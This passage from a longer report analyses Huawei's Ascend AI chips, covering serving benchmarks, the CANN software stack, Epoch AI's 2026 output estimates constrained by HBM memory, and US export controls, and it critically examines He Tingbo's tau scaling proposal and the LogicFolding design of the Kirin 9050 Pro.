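| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 |

A 910C therefore did about 90% as much work as an H100 in both stages, although its peak 8-bit speed is only about three-quarters as high. This is good evidence that a well-tuned Ascend system can serve a large model efficiently. But the comparison is loose, because the H100 and the H800 test profile handled larger batches in decode, and DeepSeek's live service served real users. The paper's headline prefill figure of 6,688 tokens a second is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load across the experts.

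The team also found that prefill throughput rose by up to 52% when the chips fetched stored context over UnifiedBus instead of the ordinary data-centre network. Generating tokens faster for each user reduced each chip's total output, from 1,943 tokens a second with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token to 538 with a limit of 15 milliseconds.

The main drawback of this approach is its power use, which the paper does not compare. Patel, Nishball and Xie estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix 384 drew roughly four times the power of an NVL72 rack for less than twice the computing. That matters less in China, where electricity is easier to obtain than advanced chips.

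### CANN and training on Ascend

Developers use Ascend chips through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. CANN translates models written in standard frameworks, such as PyTorch, into instructions for the chips and supplies tuned routines for common operations. Zuo and colleagues write that CANN makes moving existing programs to Ascend "almost friction-free".

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers, so it went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The Financial Times, which broke the story in August 2025, relied on unnamed sources. The failure is compatible with the good results for DeepSeek-R1, because training a model is more demanding than running one. In training, thousands of chips have to stay in step for weeks, and one fault can stop them all, whereas a service answering users can route requests around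 a broken server.

Other developers have completed training runs on Ascend. Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of the chips. The Chinese company Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend hardware. These cases show that training on Ascend is possible, at least for Huawei's own engineers and for smaller models, but not that it is as cheap or reliable as training on Nvidia chips. Huawei now says that its Ascend 950 cloud service can sustain training for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes, which would address the weakness in reliability.

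Huawei has tried to attract more developers. Xu promised to open-source most of CANN by the end of 2025, but offered only open interfaces for the compiler. Huawei (2026) later described CANN as fully open-sourced. The 950 can also run code in the style CUDA uses, which earlier Ascends could not. Wang counted 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, a small number for a platform meant to replace Nvidia's.

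### Memory supply and output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips. Its analysts worked from memory, which they consider the tightest limit on Huawei's production. They estimated how much of each type Huawei could get, matched each type to the chip that can use it, and then converted the chips into H100-equivalents. For the 950, they divided its 8-bit speed by the H100's, which gives 0.51. The 910C does not support the same 8-bit format, so they compared 16-bit speeds. Xu's figure of 300 PFLOPS for 384 910Cs works out at 0.78 each, or 0.79 of an H100. With these ratios the Huawei total can be rebuilt:

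| Chip | Memory source | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia's total is 23 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's is just under 4% of that. Only 14% of Huawei's computing power would come from chips with Chinese HBM, and 43% would depend on foreign memory. Each older 910C counts as more H100-equivalents than a 950 because the newer chip has less silicon.

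The foreign memory comes mostly from a stockpile. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before US controls on it took effect around the start of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. A 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight, and the analysts assume that packaging ruins a fifth of the chips. On that basis, Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 910Cs, and HBM smuggled in 2025 is enough for the other 150,000. Epoch AI expects all of this memory to be used up by the end of 2026.

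Huawei will then depend on CXMT, on a smaller Chinese producer called XMC, and on smugglers. CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, whose forecasts Epoch AI uses, expects that to rise to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Other Chinese chip designers will want a share. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. By then memory would be less of a problem for Huawei and chip speed more of one, since Nvidia's chips will have about nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's.

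Several of these inputs are weak. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure speculative because it inferred the figure from unusual revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips. It also assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity only at the end of each year and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished Ascend. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without them, Huawei's total would be about 1.24 million H100-equivalents, still only 5.4% of Nvidia's. Logic dies could also limit production. The 430,000 910Cs need at least 860,000 dies, close to the most that could be left from the TSMC stock, so SMIC probably has to make some of them.

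The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which gives that figure some outside support. Huawei's large deficit in total output is much more certain than any single estimate in the table. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%. H100-equivalents ignore memory, networking and software. Huawei does somewhat better when measured by memory bandwidth, but Epoch AI thinks the computing figures overstate its real position because its CANN software is immature.

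Epoch AI made the estimate before Wang moved the 960DT forward. The change hardly affects 2026, and it may not add much computing power in 2027 either. A 960DT has twice the speed and twice the memory of a 950DT, so a given amount of HBM would yield fewer, faster chips with the same total computing power. Supply is tight enough that DeepSeek's planned order of 160,000 950DTs would take half of those in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

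### Nvidia's access to China

Huawei's position looks much stronger inside China. By November 2026, ServerNews had reported a claim by Huawei's head that Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's there. The claim is believable and compatible with a 4% ratio worldwide, because the US and Chinese governments have kept Nvidia's sales in China low.

The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (November 2026). The rules for older chips have changed repeatedly. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, an improved H100, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case. Chinese officials had told large technology companies to avoid certain Nvidia chips, and they stopped H200s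 at customs before approving some purchases. The current position is unclear because ServerNews mentioned a new ban on H200 deliveries in November 2026 without naming the government responsible.

Sales inside China also understate how much Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips, because these companies can rent the chips in other countries. The US government acted to restrict this on 16 November 2026, in the same interim rule that tightened checks on foundries' customers. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies now have to identify their end users, and sellers need additional licences to send chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, said the restrictions would hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of domestic alternatives.

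## He Tingbo's tau scaling proposal and the first folded chip, 2026

Even when thousands of Ascend chips are linked together, the speed of each one still depends heavily on how many transistors SMIC can fit on a die. On 25 May 2026, He Tingbo proposed a way around that limit in a keynote at the International Symposium on Circuits and Systems, an engineering conference in Shanghai. She wanted the industry to measure progress by how long signals take to arrive instead of how small the transistors are, a principle she called the tau scaling law. In September, Huawei began selling a phone with the first chip to use LogicFolding, the main technique she described.

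### Delay as the measure of progress

*A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026) argues that the benefit of shrinking transistors was always the time it saved. Smaller transistors switched faster, and because they sat closer together, signals had less far to travel. Since the 7-nanometre generation, the gains from shrinking have flattened while costs have risen, and Huawei, which cannot buy EUV machines, reached that point before its rivals. If time was the real benefit, engineers can try to reduce delay in other ways.

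In a circuit, the delay is a time constant, tau:

τ = R × C

R is the resistance a signal meets, and C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. A smaller tau lets a circuit switch faster (CGTN, 2026). Both R and C grow with the length of a wire, so doubling the length of a plain wire roughly quadruples its delay. Designers limit this delay with buffers, small amplifiers that refresh the signal along the way, but buffers take up area and use power.

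Huawei (2026) describes four levels at which engineers can reduce tau:

- in devices, by lowering the resistance and capacitance of transistors and their connections;
- in circuits, by stacking layers to shorten the wires;
- in chips, by arranging software and hardware so that processors wait less for data;
- in whole systems, by speeding up messages between chips, which is the purpose of UnifiedBus.

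Above the circuit level, tau means waiting time rather than R × C. He Tingbo writes the total as a function of the four taus without specifying the function. She says each generation divides tau by a factor, which in Huawei's experience is about 1.3 a year for phones and up to 10 a year for AI. Since the factor varies by product and comes from Huawei's own results, the "law" works better as a design goal than as a prediction. Gordon Moore's observation that transistor density doubles about every two years was much easier for outsiders to check.

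She argues for applying the idea to AI on the grounds that moving data takes over 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster, but she gives no source for the figure. The general point is well established, since fetching a number from memory outside a chip takes far more energy than multiplying it.

She also says her team brought 381 chips to mass production between May 2020 and May 2026, and Huawei describes all of them as based on tau scaling. The number shows how much design work HiSilicon kept doing under sanctions. It is weak evidence for the new method, because none of the 381 was a folded phone chip on sale and Huawei has not explained how the principle changed each design.

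### How LogicFolding works

An ordinary chip has one layer of transistors with metal wiring above it. LogicFolding divides the circuit between two such layers:

1. Designers look for the longest and slowest wires inside a block, such as a processor core, and rearrange the block so that the two ends of those wires lie one above the other.
2. The foundry makes the two layers on separate wafers, each with its own transistors and wiring, and finishes each surface with copper pads set in oxide.
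3. Machines polish the wafers, align them face to face, press them together and heat them slowly. The oxide surfaces bond, and the copper pads expand and fuse into continuous metal. This is hybrid bonding.
4. Signals that used to run sideways for hundreds of micrometres can now cross to the other layer through a pad a few micrometres away.

Each vertical link adds some resistance and capacitance, so folding a path helps only if the shorter wire saves more delay than the link adds. The spacing of the pads is therefore critical. The top wires on a Kirin die are 720 nanometres apart, and signals have to spread out sideways to reach pads that are much farther apart than that. He Tingbo's rule of thumb is to keep the pad spacing below three times the wire spacing. In the 2026 Kirin, the pads are 1.5 micrometres apart, about twice the wire spacing.

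Her second paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026), compares this with some of the most advanced commercial logic chips, whose vertical connections are about 10 micrometres apart. That spacing allows fewer than a million links per 100 square millimetres. The Kirin has about 50 million links, of which 10 to 15% carry signals. Wires are 20% shorter on typical folded cores and up to 70% shorter on some critical paths. In one block, engineers shortened the clock wiring by 28% and cut the number of clock buffers from 43,600 to 19,000.

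Huawei bonds whole wafers because machines can align them more accurately than individual dies. But the factory cannot sort the dies first, so it may bond a good die to a faulty one.

### Huawei's measurements

Huawei sells the new chip, called the Kirin 2026 in the papers, as the Kirin 9050 Pro. It launched on 7 September 2026 in the Mate XT 2, a phone that folds in three. The papers compare it with the single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro of 2025.

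Transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre. He Tingbo calls this a 55% increase. *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (凤凰网科技, 2026), which reports Huawei's official figures, gives a more exact 53.5%. Huawei's density figure includes the transistors in both layers but divides by the area of one. Averaged over both layers, the new density is 119 million per square millimetre of silicon, lower than before. Huawei also calculates density from the dimensions of a standard circuit cell instead of counting transistors, and only 68% of a Kirin's area is in use.

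The power figures compare the chips when they do the same work:

| Block | Power | Power density | Voltage | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPU (AI) | −66% | −73% | 0.85 V to 0.55 V | −63% |
| GPU (graphics) | −58% | – | 0.2 V lower | – |
| CPU performance core | −41% | Slightly lower | 0.2 V lower | −9% |
| DSP (signal processing) | −25% | +24% | – | – |

Huawei has been careless with these numbers elsewhere. In November it advertised the NPU's 66% power reduction as a 66% gain in energy efficiency, but using 66% less power for the same work would nearly triple efficiency. It also gave a figure of 45% for the GPU. The September paper is more useful because it includes voltages and clock speeds.

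### The heat objection

The main objection to LogicFolding in May was heat, because a chip that gets too hot has to slow down. Two active layers release their heat within the footprint of one, and heat from the lower layer has to pass through the upper layer to escape.

He Tingbo's reply starts from the textbook formula for the power a circuit uses when it switches:

P = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, C is the capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. She says that switching accounts for roughly 90% of a phone chip's power in daily use, and that most of the capacitance is in the wires. She compares the chip to an office worker who spends more energy on the commute than at the desk. LogicFolding shortens the wires, so the chip produces less heat.

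By her own figures for the NPU, this is only a small part of the explanation. Lowering the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 V reduced V² to 42% of its old value, and the clock fell to 37%. Together these changes would cut power to about 15%, but it fell only to 34%. The remaining term, α × C, must therefore have grown about 2.2 times, whereas shorter wires alone would have reduced it.

The capacitance switched per cycle grew by a factor of 2.2 because the new NPU has four large cores, while the old one had one large core and two small ones. The new NPU does the same work at 37% of the clock speed, so it does about 2.7 times as much per cycle. Each unit of work therefore switches about 19% less capacitance. Shorter wires may account for that reduction, although the NPU's design also changed. The lower voltage alone cut the energy for each unit of work by 58%, and He Tingbo acknowledges later in the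 paper that voltage contributed more than wire length.

Folding made room for the extra cores, but a larger flat chip could also have held them. The NPU's power density fell by more than its power, so its footprint must have grown, by about a quarter on these figures. If the NPU fills both layers, it uses about 2.5 times as much silicon as before. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro rastavljen do detalja* (Božović, 2026) also reports a much larger NPU. This growth is hard to reconcile with He Tingbo's remark that folding shrinks the NPU's footprint.

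The CPU core is better evidence for folding itself, because designers cannot split its work among many slow copies. If the old core ran at about 1 V, the lower voltage and clock would cut its power by 42%, almost exactly the reported saving. Shorter paths probably allowed the lower voltage, since a circuit with less delay can reach the same speed at a lower voltage.

She also reports that the DSP produces more heat per square millimetre than before, because its footprint shrank by 40% while its power use fell by only 25%. She says the 2027 version has already corrected this. At full speed, she reports, the NPU, GPU and CPU also have higher power densities than those of the old chip. The NPU then performs 70 trillion operations a second at 0.7 V, 141% more than its predecessor. By the same formula, it would draw about a third more power than the old NPU.

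A folded phone chip can therefore stay cool if its designers use the extra hardware to run it slowly. He Tingbo acknowledges this condition, calling low power a "companion discipline, not a free consequence of the law".

### Independent tests

The Chinese review channel Geekerwan tested the chip in September. According to 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026), the chip's CPU used over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at the same clock speed. That is consistent with Huawei's figure of 41%, which also reflects a 9% lower clock speed. Geekerwan measured the NPU at 67.7 trillion operations a second, close to the advertised 70 trillion.

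The article also gives scores from Geekbench 7, a general processor test:

| Chip | Single core | All cores |
|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 1,596 | 6,802 |

In Geekbench 7, the new Kirin beats Apple's 2023 chip, the A17 Pro, on multi-core performance but is far behind it on single-core performance. The Kirin ran at reduced clock speeds because the benchmark had not yet been adapted to Huawei's operating system, and 快科技 estimates that its real performance is 10 to 15% higher. Even a 15% increase would leave its single-core score well below the A17 Pro's. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei is about three years behind Apple in phone chips, down from four with the previous generation.

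### A second die mostly of cache

On 30 September the analysis firm Kurnal Insights published photographs of the chip's two dies. Each measures 120.65 square millimetres, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). About 54 million pads spaced 1.5 micrometres apart would fit in that area, which supports Huawei's figure for the number of links. One die holds the main computing logic, and the other holds mostly cache, fast memory for data the processor will soon need again.

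A laboratory also cut the chip open for Geekerwan. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that SMIC made the upper die on its N+3 process and the lower die on the older N+2, though neither company has confirmed this. About 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals up through the lower die, and the space around them takes up about 8% of that die's usable area.

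Bùi compares the design to AMD's 3D V-Cache, which puts extra cache on a separate die. The Kirin divides its circuits more finely. In the fastest CPU core, most of the execution units are on the upper die, while the first two levels of cache are on the lower die, directly beneath the units that load and store data. The GPU, NPU and modem are split similarly. Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chip products, says in 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？* that folding shortens the path between a CPU core and these caches, which is a typical critical path.

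Whether this counts as folding logic depends on the definition. He Tingbo's definition covers "digital, analog, and memory circuits", so a core split from its cache qualifies, and she describes the first version as deliberately conservative. But her May paper also describes spreading the logic gates of a single path across both layers, as if the boundary between the wafers were another layer of wiring. The photographs do not show that Huawei has done this on a large scale. Cache usually runs cooler than computing logic, so the Kirin has not yet shown that Huawei can stack two layers of hot logic.

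TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026), published a week after the keynote, dismisses LogicFolding as rebranded advanced packaging and says that engineers have known the underlying ideas for five decades, but that cost and heat prevented their wide use. The criticism of the theory is fair, but it undervalues the manufacturing, since 50 million links in a phone on general sale is a real advance on the commercial chips He Tingbo describes. Downing's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of the planned licensing. That suggests the patents have some value, though companies also license patents to avoid disputes.

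TechInsights considers China's chip design software the biggest unknown. He Tingbo calls better software the most important investment for the next decade, because existing programs cannot properly treat two dies as one circuit. Her engineers have their own preliminary tools. They must also handle small differences between wafers, which can disrupt the timing of signals that cross from one wafer to the other.

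### The "1.4 nm" target for 2031

Huawei expects its high-end chips to reach a transistor density "equivalent to 14 Å (1.4 nm) processes" by 2031. This is a target for density only. SMIC would still make transistors of roughly the 5- to 7-nanometre class, and Huawei would stack enough of them to match the number in one layer of a 1.4-nanometre chip. Epoch AI expects such a chip to have worse power efficiency, yield and cost than a real 1.4-nanometre chip.

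On Huawei's roadmap, transistor density rises by about 5% a year, from 238 million per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, and then jumps to 400 million in 2031. Two full layers at the 2025 density would hold 310 million, so the 2031 jump probably requires a third layer, denser circuits or both. Most machines for bonding two layers are outside US export controls, but the controls cover some equipment for making connections through the silicon, which Huawei would need for additional layers. He Tingbo's paper is inconsistent about when density will reach 400 million. In one place she expects it by 2031, and in another she describes a rise towards that figure between 2026 and 2035.

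Huawei already has working samples of the 2027 Kirin, with pads 1 micrometre apart and more than 100 million links. Xu Songyu said in October that all tests so far had met expectations. Huawei plans to raise the CPU's top clock speed from 3.1 GHz in 2026 to 4 GHz in 2029.

### Folding an Ascend chip

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in an AI chip for the first time around 2030, in the Ascend 990. He Tingbo argues for stacking AI chips because doubling the width of a die quadruples its computing area but only doubles the length of its edges, where memory, network links and power all connect today. If Huawei bonded memory to the face of the die, the connections could grow as fast as the computing area.

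Large dies make this much harder. When a factory bonds whole wafers, a stack works only if both dies do, so its yield is the square of the yield for one die. Epoch AI's example again assumes that 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work, which means 49% of two-die phone stacks would work. Only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and only 1 to 2% of stacks made from them. About 12% of stacks made from two 400-square-millimetre dies, the size used in the Ascend 950, would work. If SMIC raised the Kirin yield to 90%, 81% of phone stacks and 29% of the 800-square-millimetre stacks would work. These estimates don't account for bonding failures or for partly faulty dies that could still be used.

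Huawei could avoid much of the loss by bonding individual dies that have passed a test, but the links would probably have to be farther apart.

Stacking also puts more computing into each package but does not increase Huawei's supply of wafers. The Kirin's NPU saves energy by running extra silicon at low speed, which makes sense in a phone with a small battery. This approach is less attractive for Ascend, because China has more trouble obtaining advanced dies than electricity. AI chips also draw hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Their owners usually want to run them close to full speed, where He Tingbo's own measurements show higher power density.

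Nvidia will probably stack its chips sooner. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation in 2028 to have at least two layers of logic made on a 1.6-nanometre-class process, with a combined density of over 500 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei's 2028 chip, the Ascend 970, will have one layer and a density of about 137 million. Even the 400 million that Huawei hopes to reach in 2031 would be lower than Feynman's density, even though Huawei's way of calculating density gives higher figures than Epoch AI's.
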